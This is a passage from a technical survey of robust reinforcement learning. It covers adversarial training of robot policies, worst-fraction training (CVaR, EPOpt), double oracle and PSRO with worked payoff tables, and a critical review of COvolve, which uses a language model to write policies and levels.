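| Noisy gradient search (Langevin dynamics) | The worst level for a fixed policy | Slow |
| Conservative policy iteration | A nearly worst level for a fixed policy | Error grows with the strength of the links between states |
| Actor–critic | A policy within ε of the best stationary one | About 1/ε⁴ iterations, each with a search for the worst level |

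Conservative policy iteration also works on rectangular sets. With S states, it reaches any accuracy ε in a number of iterations proportional to S²/ε². The bound for the best earlier gradient method was larger by a factor of S³A, where A is the number of actions. That factor is four million with 100 states and four actions, although a smaller bound on iterations does not guarantee a shorter running time.

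All these methods assume that the agent observes the state and uses a stationary policy, so they miss anything it could gain from memory.

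## Training the adversary alongside the policy

A physics simulator rarely has a rectangular level set, and it usually has too many states to list. The most direct way to approximate maximin in such cases is to replace the exact minimum with a second learner whose reward is the negative of the agent's. Both learners improve by trial and error, and neither requires the transition probabilities.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2000) set up a contest between an "actor" and a "disturber". They took the idea from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright. With linear dynamics, the learned policy matched the analytical H∞ solution. In a nonlinear version, where the controller first had to swing the pole up, the policy coped with changes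 in weight and friction that caused a standard reinforcement-learning controller to fail.

### One round of alternating training

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. Its method, RARL, trains an agent (the "protagonist") and an adversary on simulated robots such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. At every time step, both networks receive the full state, which for the hopper means the positions and velocities of its joints. The agent then chooses motor commands while the adversary chooses forces on fixed points of the body, such as the hopper's foot. The agent receives a reward r for the step, and the adversary receives −r.

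Each round of training has two phases:

1. The adversary's weights stay fixed while the agent runs a batch of episodes against it and updates its own weights to raise its return. The agent repeats this a set number of times.
2. The agent's weights stay fixed while the adversary does the same with the opposite goal.

Both sides use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a gradient method that limits how far one update can change a policy. On most tasks Pinto and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

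The adversary learned some disturbances a designer might not have thought of. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole vertical, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have slowed the cart to steady the pole.

The designer controls the adversary's strength by capping the size of its forces. With a cap of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the cap is very high, training becomes unstable, and the adversary may be able to make the task impossible. Pinto and colleagues liken a higher cap to training on a lower percentile of returns, but this is only an analogy, since no formula converts a force into a percentile.

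"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares 50 RARL policies per task, each trained from a different random seed, with policies that TRPO trained without an adversary. With no disturbance at test time, RARL had the higher mean return on four of the five tasks, and the two methods were about equal on the pendulum. The gap between the best single policies was smaller. RARL's best policy had a higher return on the half-cheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and the walker (5,854 to 5,418), and a slightly lower one on the swimmer and the hopper. RARL policies were also more robust to newly trained adversaries and to changes in the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

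*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on small unmanned aircraft, uses the same alternation with a different optimiser.

### Acting at every step or once per episode

An adversary that chooses forces at every step has a policy of its own. If it applies force b in state s with probability ν(s, b), the agent faces the transition probabilities

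P_ν(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ν(s, b) P(s, a, b, s′).

We can therefore treat the adversary's whole policy as a single level. If the adversary can choose its probabilities separately in each state, these levels form a convex s-rectangular set, so memory gives the agent no advantage. In practice, the adversary is a network whose weights affect all states at once, which restricts its choices somewhat.

When the adversary instead sets a level once before the episode, memory can help the agent, as it did in the two-door game. Training against forces chosen at each step may therefore produce a policy that is too cautious for a robot whose friction is unknown but constant.

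Forces can't reproduce the effect of every change of level, either. Pinto and colleagues argue that high friction acts like an extra force against the direction of motion. Extra mass in the torso acts like a force on the torso, but their adversaries for the hopper and the walker could push only on the feet. Their objective therefore doesn't guarantee the robustness to torso mass that they measured in their experiments.

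An adversary that acts throughout an episode also learns more easily than one that sets the level. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the first receives 1,000 rewards, each soon after the force that helped to cause it. The second receives only the agent's return and has to work out from it which of its many choices mattered.

### Why gradient steps circle the equilibrium

Alternating best responses can cycle forever, and taking small gradient steps instead doesn't always prevent this. The standard example is a game with payoff xy, in which the agent chooses x to maximise the payoff and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

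This is the two-door game for stationary policies in another form. Let the agent take the left door with probability 1/2 + x, and let the adversary pick the left level with probability 1/2 + y. The agent's expected return is then 2.37 + 9.47xy. Dropping the constants leaves xy.

The gradient of xy is y for the agent and x for the adversary. If both take a step of size η at the same time, the new values are

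x′ = x + ηy, y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1 for any step size. At η = 0.1, the pair goes around the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and ends each lap 37% further out. If the agent starts with a slight preference for the left door, at x = 0.1 and y = 0, the pair reaches a distance of 0.5 after about five laps, by which time the agent swings between nearly always left and nearly always right.

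RARL updates the two sides in turn. In this game, if each side takes one step of size η < 2 per turn, x² + ηxy + y² stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium without converging or diverging. Several consecutive steps by one side equal one larger step, because that side's gradient does not change while the other side is fixed. Twenty-five steps of 0.1 per turn therefore act like one step of 2.5, and each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about four until the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

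When the policy and the adversary alternate single steps, their averages over time converge. Each update changes x by ηy, so the average of y over T steps is (x_T − x₀)/(ηT), which goes to 0 because x stays bounded. The average of x converges by a similar argument. An agent that drew one of its past policies at random would therefore come close to equilibrium play, although its latest policy never does. Averaging the weights of its past networks would not have the same effect, because a network's action probabilities are not linear in its weights.

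### Ways to steady the training

One remedy is to let the adversary search more thoroughly before the agent moves. In the two-door game, suppose the adversary moves to the worst level, y = −1/2 or 1/2, before each agent step, and the agent's step size is 0.1. The agent then moves 0.05 towards x = 0 each round until it is within 0.05 of it, and stays that close. In effect, it is doing gradient ascent on its worst-case return. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a similar double loop, with several adversary steps for each policy step. Under its conditions, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best worst-case return is proportional to log(1/ε), and the number of gradient evaluations to log²(1/ε). The proof uses a condition of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz type, which roughly means that gradients cannot vanish far from an optimum. This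 rules out traps like the one in Li's two-button game.

Penalizing the adversary also steadies training. If the payoff becomes xy + (λ/2)y², the adversary loses by moving away from y = 0. Simultaneous steps then multiply the distance from the equilibrium by an average of √(1 − ηλ + η²), which is below 1 when λ is between η and 2. But the penalty can move the equilibrium. If it pulls the adversary towards some other value c, the agent's equilibrium choice becomes x = λc instead of 0, which is no longer the maximin policy.

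*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a self-driving policy alongside an adversary that generates the movements of other traffic. The adversary has to stay close to a reference model of how traffic behaves. The paper proves that alternating updates converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game in an idealised setting, but the proof does not cover the networks trained in practice.

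*Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces the instability to adversaries that learn faster than the agent and overwhelm it. Its objective, which the adversary tries to raise, is the ratio of the agent's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. Doubling every disturbance quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary therefore gains nothing from larger disturbances alone, and the designer does not have to set the weight of a separate penalty on their size.

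Training several adversaries makes it harder for the agent to specialise against one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) keeps a group of adversaries and updates only the k that do the most damage. In tests against newly trained adversaries, this method beat an earlier one that averages over the whole group. Updating every adversary worked badly, even when the test opponent was the most damaging member of the agent's own training group.

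*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to improve the estimates that each side learns from. A critic is a network that estimates the return after a given state and action, and its estimates become unreliable when the opponent keeps changing. UACER gives each side K critics and uses the mean of their estimates plus β times the standard deviation. Over training, β falls from 1 to nearly 0, so both sides first explore actions on which the critics disagree and later rely on the mean.

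Their theorem about these estimates has a gap. It assumes that each critic is correct on average, but the proof treats the mean of the K critics as exactly correct. The mean of K independent estimates, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of σ/√K, so it does not generally converge to the true value while K is fixed. The theorem also doesn't show that the two policies converge to an equilibrium.

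The case for UACER therefore rests on its experiments, which cover four simulated control tasks with five seeds and 200 rounds of training each. One of the five baselines is soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no adversary. The other four are RARL and three refinements of it. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the gradient steps, CAT makes the adversary stronger on a fixed schedule, and QARL starts with a partly random adversary and gradually makes it more rational.

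The same group later proposed RACER in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). RACER changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) is large when the robot is close to falling. This gives the adversary a reason to hold back in states from which the agent could learn little, making it gentler than a minimax adversary. RACER also adds a penalty when an agent's two critics disagree.

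For both papers, the final test freezes the trained agent and trains a new adversary against it. The table shows the returns in this test and their spread across seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cartpole-Swingup Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 | 14 ± 16 | 107 ± 183 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 227 ± 54 | 15 ± 14 | 0 ± 0 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 193 ± 14 | 10 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 |
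| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 | 9 ± 8 | 111 ± 189 |
| UACER | **342 ± 8** | **313 ± 30** | **97 ± 17** | **335 ± 7** |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 | – | – |

The two papers give identical baseline figures for the tasks they share, but the UACER paper calls the ± values standard errors and the RACER paper calls them standard deviations. They must be standard deviations if returns are never negative, as in the usual versions of these tasks. The standard error of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their mean, and one of the figures is 107 ± 183.

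With five seeds, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5. UACER leads RARL by 84 on Walker-Run, with a standard error of about 23 for the difference, and its leads on Hopper-Hop and the cartpole task are also clear. Its lead of 20 over QARL on Cheetah-Run has a standard error of 23 and could easily be chance. UACER was steadier than the baselines on the cartpole task, where its performance fell by an average of 17% between consecutive evaluations, compared with 36% for the next best method. On Cheetah-Run, four of the five baselines had smaller falls.

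The evidence for RACER is weaker. Its lead over RARL on Walker-Run is 42, with a standard error of about 31. On Hopper-Stand it scored 190 ± 191 against RARL's 153 ± 112, and on Cartpole-Balance it scored about the same as SAC and QARL. The RACER paper does not include UACER among its baselines, although UACER scored higher on both shared tasks. The critic penalty results are also hard to interpret. Penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 improved the score on all four tasks compared with no penalty, but 0.001, which lies between them, lowered it on all four. Random variation between seeds could produce this pattern.

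### Training on the worst fraction of sampled levels

Sampling avoids training two learners against each other. Its simplest version, domain randomisation, trains the policy for the average return. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to the uncertain physical parameters of a vehicle's powertrain. But a policy can have nearly the best possible average return and still do very badly in a small region of the parameters, as *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) points out.

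A compromise is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of levels. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case return as α approaches 0, provided that every level has some probability of being drawn.

The earlier table of invented returns shows the transition. With equal weights on the three levels, running straight ahead has the better average, 0.6 to 0.5. At α = 2/3, only each policy's two worst levels count, and the policies tie at 0.45. For any smaller α, following the wall is better. At α = 1/3, the scores are the worst-case returns, 0.1 for running straight ahead and 0.4 for following the wall.

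CVaR also describes an adversary with limited power. If β is the distribution that the levels come from, then

CVaR_α(π) = min over β′ of Σ β′(θ) U_θ(π), where β′(θ) ≤ β(θ)/α for every level θ.

The adversary can make each level at most 1/α times as likely as before. With 100 equally likely levels and α = 0.05, it must spread its probability over at least five of them. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea within an episode, where CVaR corresponds to an adversary with one budget for the whole trajectory instead of a separate limit at each step.

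*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) turned this objective into a training method. The experiments used a simulated hopper and half-cheetah with four uncertain parameters: mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia. In each iteration, EPOpt draws 240 levels, runs one episode on each, and keeps the fraction α with the lowest returns. TRPO then updates the policy on those episodes alone (24 of the 240 when α = 0.1). Using a small α from the start made learning unstable, because the agent saw too few successful episodes to imitate. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

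They tested the resulting hopper policies on a grid of parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 | 352 |
| α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 | 984 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
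| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Much of the improvement came simply from varying the levels. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 then doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. Lowering it further to 0.05 brought little benefit, raising the 5th percentile by 44 but reducing both the mean and the 10th percentile. This may be because each update at 0.05 relies on only 12 episodes. To keep the number of useful episodes constant as α shrinks, the number of simulated episodes must grow in proportion to 1/α, so approaching maximin in this way takes more and more computation.

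EPOpt ranks single episodes rather than levels, so it can treat bad luck as a sign of a hard level. Suppose every episode on one level earns 0.4, while episodes on another earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second level has the higher average return, 0.5, but EPOpt selects its failed episodes first.

The method also depends on the distribution of levels. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training over a very broad range can make a robot cautious and imprecise even under normal conditions, while a narrow range may leave out the real conditions. EPOpt can use Bayes' rule to correct a poor initial distribution with data from the target environment. In one simulated test, the hopper's true mass and friction were far from the levels that were initially likely, and EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes in the target environment.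 TRPO starting from random weights would have needed more than 20,000.

### How strong the guarantee is

Adversarial training aims for a policy that does well against the adversary it trained with, and worst-fraction training aims for one that does well on the levels drawn during training. The adversary's forces and the drawn levels may not include the true worst case, so a high return at the end of adversarial training may only mean that the adversary was weak.

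Random draws can miss rare levels. The chance that 100 independent draws all miss the worst 1% of levels is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. EPOpt makes 240 draws in each iteration, which lowers the chance to 9% per iteration. Over 200 iterations it draws 48,000 levels, but if a group of levels has a combined probability of one in a million, there is still a 95% chance that none of the draws comes from that group.

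A low-probability failure can thus remain after training, but testing on fresh samples can bound how common such failures are. Suppose that returns are deterministic and that a finished policy earns at least 0.4 on each of 299 newly drawn levels. Then, with 95% confidence, it earns less than 0.4 on fewer than 1% of levels, weighted by their probability. This bounds a percentile of the return, but not how low the return could be on the remaining levels.

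In adversarial training, a good average result against the current opponent is also not enough to show that the policies are near an equilibrium. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, point out that two policies can produce a return close to the value of the game without being close to an equilibrium. In the two-door game, "always left" earns 2.37 against an even mixture of levels, which is exactly the value for stationary policies, but the right level reduces its return to 0. Certifying a near-equilibrium requires an upper bound on how much each side could gain by switching policies while the other stays fixed. The tests with newly trained adversaries estimate the adversary's possible gain only from below, because any search for a worst case can miss it.

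## Solving a growing table of policies and levels

Two learners that train against each other can circle an equilibrium because each responds only to its current opponent. An alternative is to keep the old policies and levels. The agent keeps a list of policies, the adversary keeps a list of levels, and a table records the return of every listed policy on every listed level. A solver finds the exact equilibrium of this small finite game. Both sides then add new entries, and the solver runs again on the larger table.

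### A linear programme for the mixture

Let m_ij be the return of policy i on level j. If the agent draws policy i with probability p_i at the start of each episode, its expected return on level j is Σ_i p_i m_ij. The weights with the best guarantee solve the linear programme

maximise v

subject to Σ_i p_i m_ij ≥ v for every listed level j,

Σ_i p_i = 1, and p_i ≥ 0 for every listed policy i.

The constraints keep v at or below the mixture's return on every level, so the largest possible v is the best worst-case return that any mixture can achieve on the table. Solving the dual programme gives the adversary's weights on the levels, and by the minimax theorem the dual's optimal value equals this largest v.

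Suppose that policy A earns 0.9 on level 1 and 0.2 on level 2, while policy B earns 0.4 and 0.8. If the agent plays A with probability p, it earns 0.4 + 0.5p on level 1 and 0.8 − 0.6p on level 2. The lower of these two rewards is highest when they are equal, at p = 4/11. This mixture guarantees about 0.58, compared with 0.40 for B, the better single policy. The adversary's weights are 6/11 on level 1 and 5/11 on level 2.

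Now add a level 3, on which A earns 0.1 and B earns 0.5.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Worst of levels 1 and 2 | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A with probability 4/11, otherwise B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | **0.58** | 0.35 |
| A with probability 1/9, otherwise B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.46** |

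The old mixture earns only 0.35 on the new level, less than B alone guarantees. Solving the programme again moves most of the weight to B and gives a guarantee of about 0.46. The adversary now puts 4/9 of its weight on level 1, 5/9 on level 3 and nothing on level 2.

Adding a level never raises the guarantee on the table, and adding a policy never lowers it. The solution for a fixed table is exact, but how well it solves the full problem depends on which policies and levels the table includes.

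### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced a systematic way to choose the new entries. In its example, a robot picks a path across a room, and an opponent picks the positions of hidden sensors to try to detect it.

Their algorithm needs two "oracles", procedures that return an exact best response for each player. In terms of policies and levels, each round has three steps:

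1. Solve the current table, which gives a mixture p of policies and a mixture q of levels.
2. Find the policy with the highest average return against q, among all policies, and add it to the table.
3. Find the level on which p earns least, among all levels, and add it too.

The two best responses also give bounds on V, the maximin value of the full game. Let u be the return of the new policy against q, and let l be the return of p on the new level. No policy can earn more than u against q, so an adversary that plays q holds every policy to u or less. The mixture p earns at least l on every level, so the agent can guarantee l. Therefore

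l ≤ V ≤ u.

The algorithm can stop when u − l falls below a chosen tolerance. The agent then holds a mixture whose guarantee is within that tolerance of the best possible.

The earlier two-door game, in which alternating best responses cycled forever, shows the difference the table makes. Suppose the table starts with the policy "always left" and the left level, and ties go to the policies that never correct themselves.

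| Round | Policy added before the round | Levels in the table | Lower bound l | Upper bound u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always left | Left | 0 | 4.74 |
| 2 | None | Left and right | 0 | 4.74 |
| 3 | Always right | Left and right | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| 4 | Left first, then correct | Left and right | 3.98 | 4.59 |
| 5 | Right first, then correct | Left and right | **4.29** | **4.29** |

In round 3 the adversary's equilibrium weights are even. The best response to this mixture is a policy that learns from its first visit and corrects itself if its first choice was wrong. This policy earns 4.29, while "always left" and "always right" both earn 2.37. The agent had no reason to prefer such a policy when it responded to a single level.

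The upper bound rises from 4.29 to 4.59 in round 4. Both are valid bounds, so the algorithm can keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far.

### When double oracle converges

Double oracle always finds an equilibrium when there are finitely many deterministic policies and levels. If both oracles return best responses already in the table, u and l both equal the table's value and the solution is exact. Otherwise the table grows, which can happen only finitely many times.

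The finite limit may be far too large to be useful, because in the worst case the table grows to include every policy and level. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this happens in rock–paper–scissors, because the only equilibrium uses all three moves. The algorithm saves work when an equilibrium needs only a few policies and levels.

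The robot's room was a favourable case. In one instance, the opponent could choose from 32 sensor placements (four positions and eight directions), but four of them had 99% of the weight at equilibrium. Because the transitions are known and only the costs vary, a single large linear programme can also solve the problem exactly. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues took 8,713 seconds to solve the linear programme, while double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. The gap is partly due to the linear programme running low on memory. On a 54 by 45 grid with 32 placements, the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds.

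*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games where double oracle is extremely slow even though one policy and one level form an equilibrium. In one of them, both players secretly choose a whole number below n. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players choose the highest number allowed. But if the table contains numbers only up to 10, the best response is 11, because it beats 10 by exactly one and also beats every lower number. The highest number in the table therefore rises by at most one per round.

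The players enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of digits. With 30 digits, there are more than a billion possible numbers, and double oracle needs several hundred million rounds on average when it starts from random numbers. The game fits the framework of levels if the adversary's number is a hidden parameter fixed before the episode.

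Although such games exist, Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough in practice, even in games with too many states to list. They also mention variants designed to converge faster, including *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), which adds randomised policies to the table.

### Stopping early

In large games there is rarely time to run the algorithm until the bounds meet, and the latest mixture is not always the best one. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three strategies per player. They measure a pair of mixtures by its exploitability, the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses, which equals u − l. Exploitability is 2 when the table contains only the first strategies and rises to 4 after one round.

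The first policy guarantees a return of −1 and the second only −2. The second policy looks better on the two levels in the table, so the linear programme gives it all the weight, but it does badly on a third level that the adversary has not yet added.

Their remedy, anytime double oracle, restricts only one side at a time. It finds the mixture of listed policies with the highest worst-case return over all levels, including those not in the table. This worst-case return cannot fall from one round to the next, because the old mixture remains available. In the example, the agent plays the first policy two thirds of the time and the second otherwise, and exploitability falls to 4/3.

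However, the agent has to find the worst level repeatedly while it adjusts the weights, and this search is NP-hard in general. For large games, McAleer and colleagues use an approximation that adjusts the weights against an opponent that is still learning. This approximation isn't guaranteed to improve steadily, though it did better than the standard method in all their experiments. If the oracles are exact, a safeguard that takes less computation is to save the mixture with the highest lower bound so far.

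### Policy Space Response Oracles

Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle to games in which exact best responses are infeasible to compute. Their method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), trains each new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's current mixture, one for each training episode. The opponents do not change while the new policy trains, so the learner faces a stationary problem and any standard algorithm can be used. PSRO then estimates the missing table entries by simulation and computes new mixture weights.

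Several older methods are special cases that differ in how they set the weights. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives iterated best response, which can cycle. Equal weights on all past opponents give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also tried rules that give every old policy a minimum probability, because training only against an equilibrium mixture can leave a policy unprepared for situations that the mixture never produces.

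PSRO applies directly to levels. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) ran it with one list of policies and one of environment parameters, in a gridworld and three simulated control tasks. They chose PSRO partly because it can run on top of existing reinforcement-learning software.

Estimation errors of at most δ in the table's entries change its value by at most δ. Errors in the best responses matter more because the bounds depend on them. A policy that falls short of the best response has a return below u, which may also be below V, so that return is no longer a valid upper bound. A weak search for levels overstates the lower bound l. The two estimated bounds can therefore meet even when neither side is close to an equilibrium.

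*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) found such errors in practice. A policy trained for one setting of the environment sometimes earned less there than a policy trained for a different setting. To address this, the paper added policies trained on slightly altered settings to the table. This takes little extra computation because the equilibrium is quick to compute, but it does not restore the upper bound.

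Lanier and colleagues note that PSRO can converge without exact best responses as long as it keeps adding new policies. With finitely many policies and levels, the table would eventually contain all of them, so we can infer little from this about a run of a few dozen rounds.

### COvolve

COvolve, the method of Sygkounas and colleagues, replaces both oracles with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the main experiments. The model writes policies and levels as Python programs. Starting from a simple level, COvolve repeats four steps:

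1. The language model writes K variants of an existing policy. COvolve runs them on the latest level and adds the one with the highest return to the table.
2. COvolve runs the policies on the levels to fill in the table. Each entry is the average over 100 episodes and lies between 0 and 1.
3. It solves the linear programme for the policy mixture.
4. The language model writes K variants of the latest level, and its prompt includes the weights of the current mixture. COvolve runs the mixture on each variant that passes a solvability check and adds the one on which the mixture earns least.

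In the pseudocode, the first step starts from the previous policy, while in the appendix it starts from the policy with the largest weight in the mixture.

A maze "level" in COvolve is a program, and the prompt requires it to generate a different layout in each episode. A table entry is therefore usually an average over many layouts. The linear programme protects the agent against the worst program but not against the worst layout. For example, a policy that solves 95 of 100 layouts and fails completely on the other five has an entry of 0.95.

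Like double oracle, the search looks for levels where the current mixture of policies gets a low return. But it takes the minimum over K variants of one program instead of over all levels, so it gives at best an upper bound on the mixture's worst-case return.

The search for policies departs further from double oracle, because a new policy has to do well only on the latest level. Double oracle would look for the best response to the adversary's whole mixture of levels. In the earlier table, the adversary's weights are 4/9, 0 and 5/9 after level 3 is added. Suppose the language model now writes two candidate policies, C and D.

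| Candidate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average against the adversary's mixture | Guarantee of the table with this candidate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

COvolve keeps C because C is better on level 3. Double oracle would choose D, which raises the guarantee from 0.46 to 0.60, while C raises it only to 0.49.

In the two-door game, fitting each policy to a single level can stop progress. If ties go to the simpler policies, the table only ever contains "always left" and "always right", and the guarantee stays at 2.37 instead of reaching 4.29. This problem is less serious in COvolve's maze and navigation tasks, where the agent observes the whole level, than in the driving task, where it does not.

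Language models can carry out the missing step. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes a similar method, in which one set of programs solves combinatorial optimisation problems and another generates them. The language model writes new programs for each set against the other set's current mixture. The method outperformed baselines that train on a fixed set of problems, but this comparison does not isolate the benefit of responding to a mixture.

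### What COvolve achieved

Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve in MiniGrid mazes with keys and doors, in a two-dimensional navigation task, and in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with a uniform mixture of all policies so far. These baselines correspond to the latest-only and equal-weight rules in PSRO.

On the levels COvolve generated, the latest policy often did worse on old levels than on the newest one, while the mixture kept its performance across all of them. This comparison favours the mixture because the linear programme sets the mixture's weights to maximise the worst-case return on those same levels. Both baselines are among the mixtures it optimises over, so apart from sampling error, the mixture's worst-case return cannot be lower than theirs.

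Average return over the generated levels is a fairer measure because the programme does not optimise it. By this measure, the mixture beat the latest policy when the equilibrium gave weight to several policies. In the main MiniGrid run, however, the latest policy had the highest average of any single policy. No mixture could have beaten it, because a mixture's average is a weighted average of its members' averages.

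The main comparison comes from one run. Each run generates its own levels, so averaging across runs would mix results from different tests. The appendix reports a second run.

Tests on standard environments that COvolve did not generate allow direct comparison between runs. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over two seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

| Test environment | Latest policy | Uniform mixture | COvolve mixture |
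|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, six rooms | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| MiniGrid, door and key | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.24 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| MiniGrid, locked room | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| CARLA, Town02 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | **0.71 ± 0.05** |

The mixture and the latest policy both get perfect results on MiniGrid, so these results are no reason to prefer the mixture. The tasks contain at most one locked door and one key, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as much simpler than the mazes that COvolve generates. The best maze policy in the main run was a search program that planned a route through the grid, including which keys to collect, and replanned after every step. Such a program doesn't need older policies to handle easier mazes.

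Town02 is a harder test because COvolve generated its driving levels in Town01, which has wider lanes and fewer intersections. The mixture's lead of 0.09 over the latest policy could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.07 if the two results are independent, and two seeds are too few to estimate the spread reliably. The lead of 0.58 over the uniform mixture is much clearer. However, a uniform mixture often draws early policies, which the language model wrote for light traffic, so this result shows that the weights matter but not that equilibrium weights are the best choice.

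The language model consistently failed when it had to write policies for the hardest level in each domain without the intermediate levels. With the older GPT-4.1, the levels were simpler and the policies weaker, but the mixture still did better than the latest policy in a single run.

Sygkounas and colleagues also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning on some of the generated levels. On the first maze level, one algorithm succeeded in 12% of episodes and another in 68.5%. On two later levels, neither ever reached the goal. The networks started without any knowledge of mazes and received a reward only at the goal, while the language model could write a standard route-planning algorithm from the start. Generated code had an advantage on these tasks, but the comparison does not measure the value of solving the table.

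The guarantee that COvolve computes applies only to levels in the table. This excludes some levels that the language model wrote, because COvolve keeps only one of the K variants in each round. The mixture at the time earned at least as much on the discarded variants as on the one COvolve kept, but the weights change in every later round, and a new mixture could do worse on the discarded variants. Keeping them in the table would extend the guarantee, but would require running each policy for 100 episodes on each extra level.

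## Unsolvable levels and changes to the objective

A stronger adversary brings training closer to the maximin objective. This makes the result worse if the level set contains a level that no policy can solve, because the adversary finds that level and the agent learns nothing from it.

### A level that every policy fails

This example uses the open room and the winding maze from the earlier table of invented returns, and adds a sealed maze in which walls surround the goal. A policy that stands still replaces the one that turns at random.

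| Policy | Open room | Winding maze | Sealed maze | Worst of the first two | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run straight ahead | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Follow the left-hand wall | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | **0.4** | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first two levels, following the wall has the best worst-case return. With the sealed maze included, all three policies have a worst-case return of 0, so all three are maximin, and so is every mixture of them. In general, suppose that every policy earns the same return c on a level θ₀, and that no policy earns less than c on any other level. Then

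min over θ in Θ of U_θ(π) = c for every π in Π,

and every policy in the class is maximin.

An exact adversary picks the sealed maze against both of the moving policies. The agent earns 0 there whatever it does, so the gradient of its return is zero and training leaves the policy unchanged. A weaker adversary might miss the sealed maze and pick the winding one, from which the agent would learn something.

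Other approximations have the same problem. In a growing table of policies and levels, the sealed maze adds a column of zeros, so every mixture of policies is an optimal solution to the linear programme and the solver may return any of them. Training on the worst 10% of sampled episodes fails in a similar way if 15% of the levels are unsolvable, because all the selected episodes can come from those levels.

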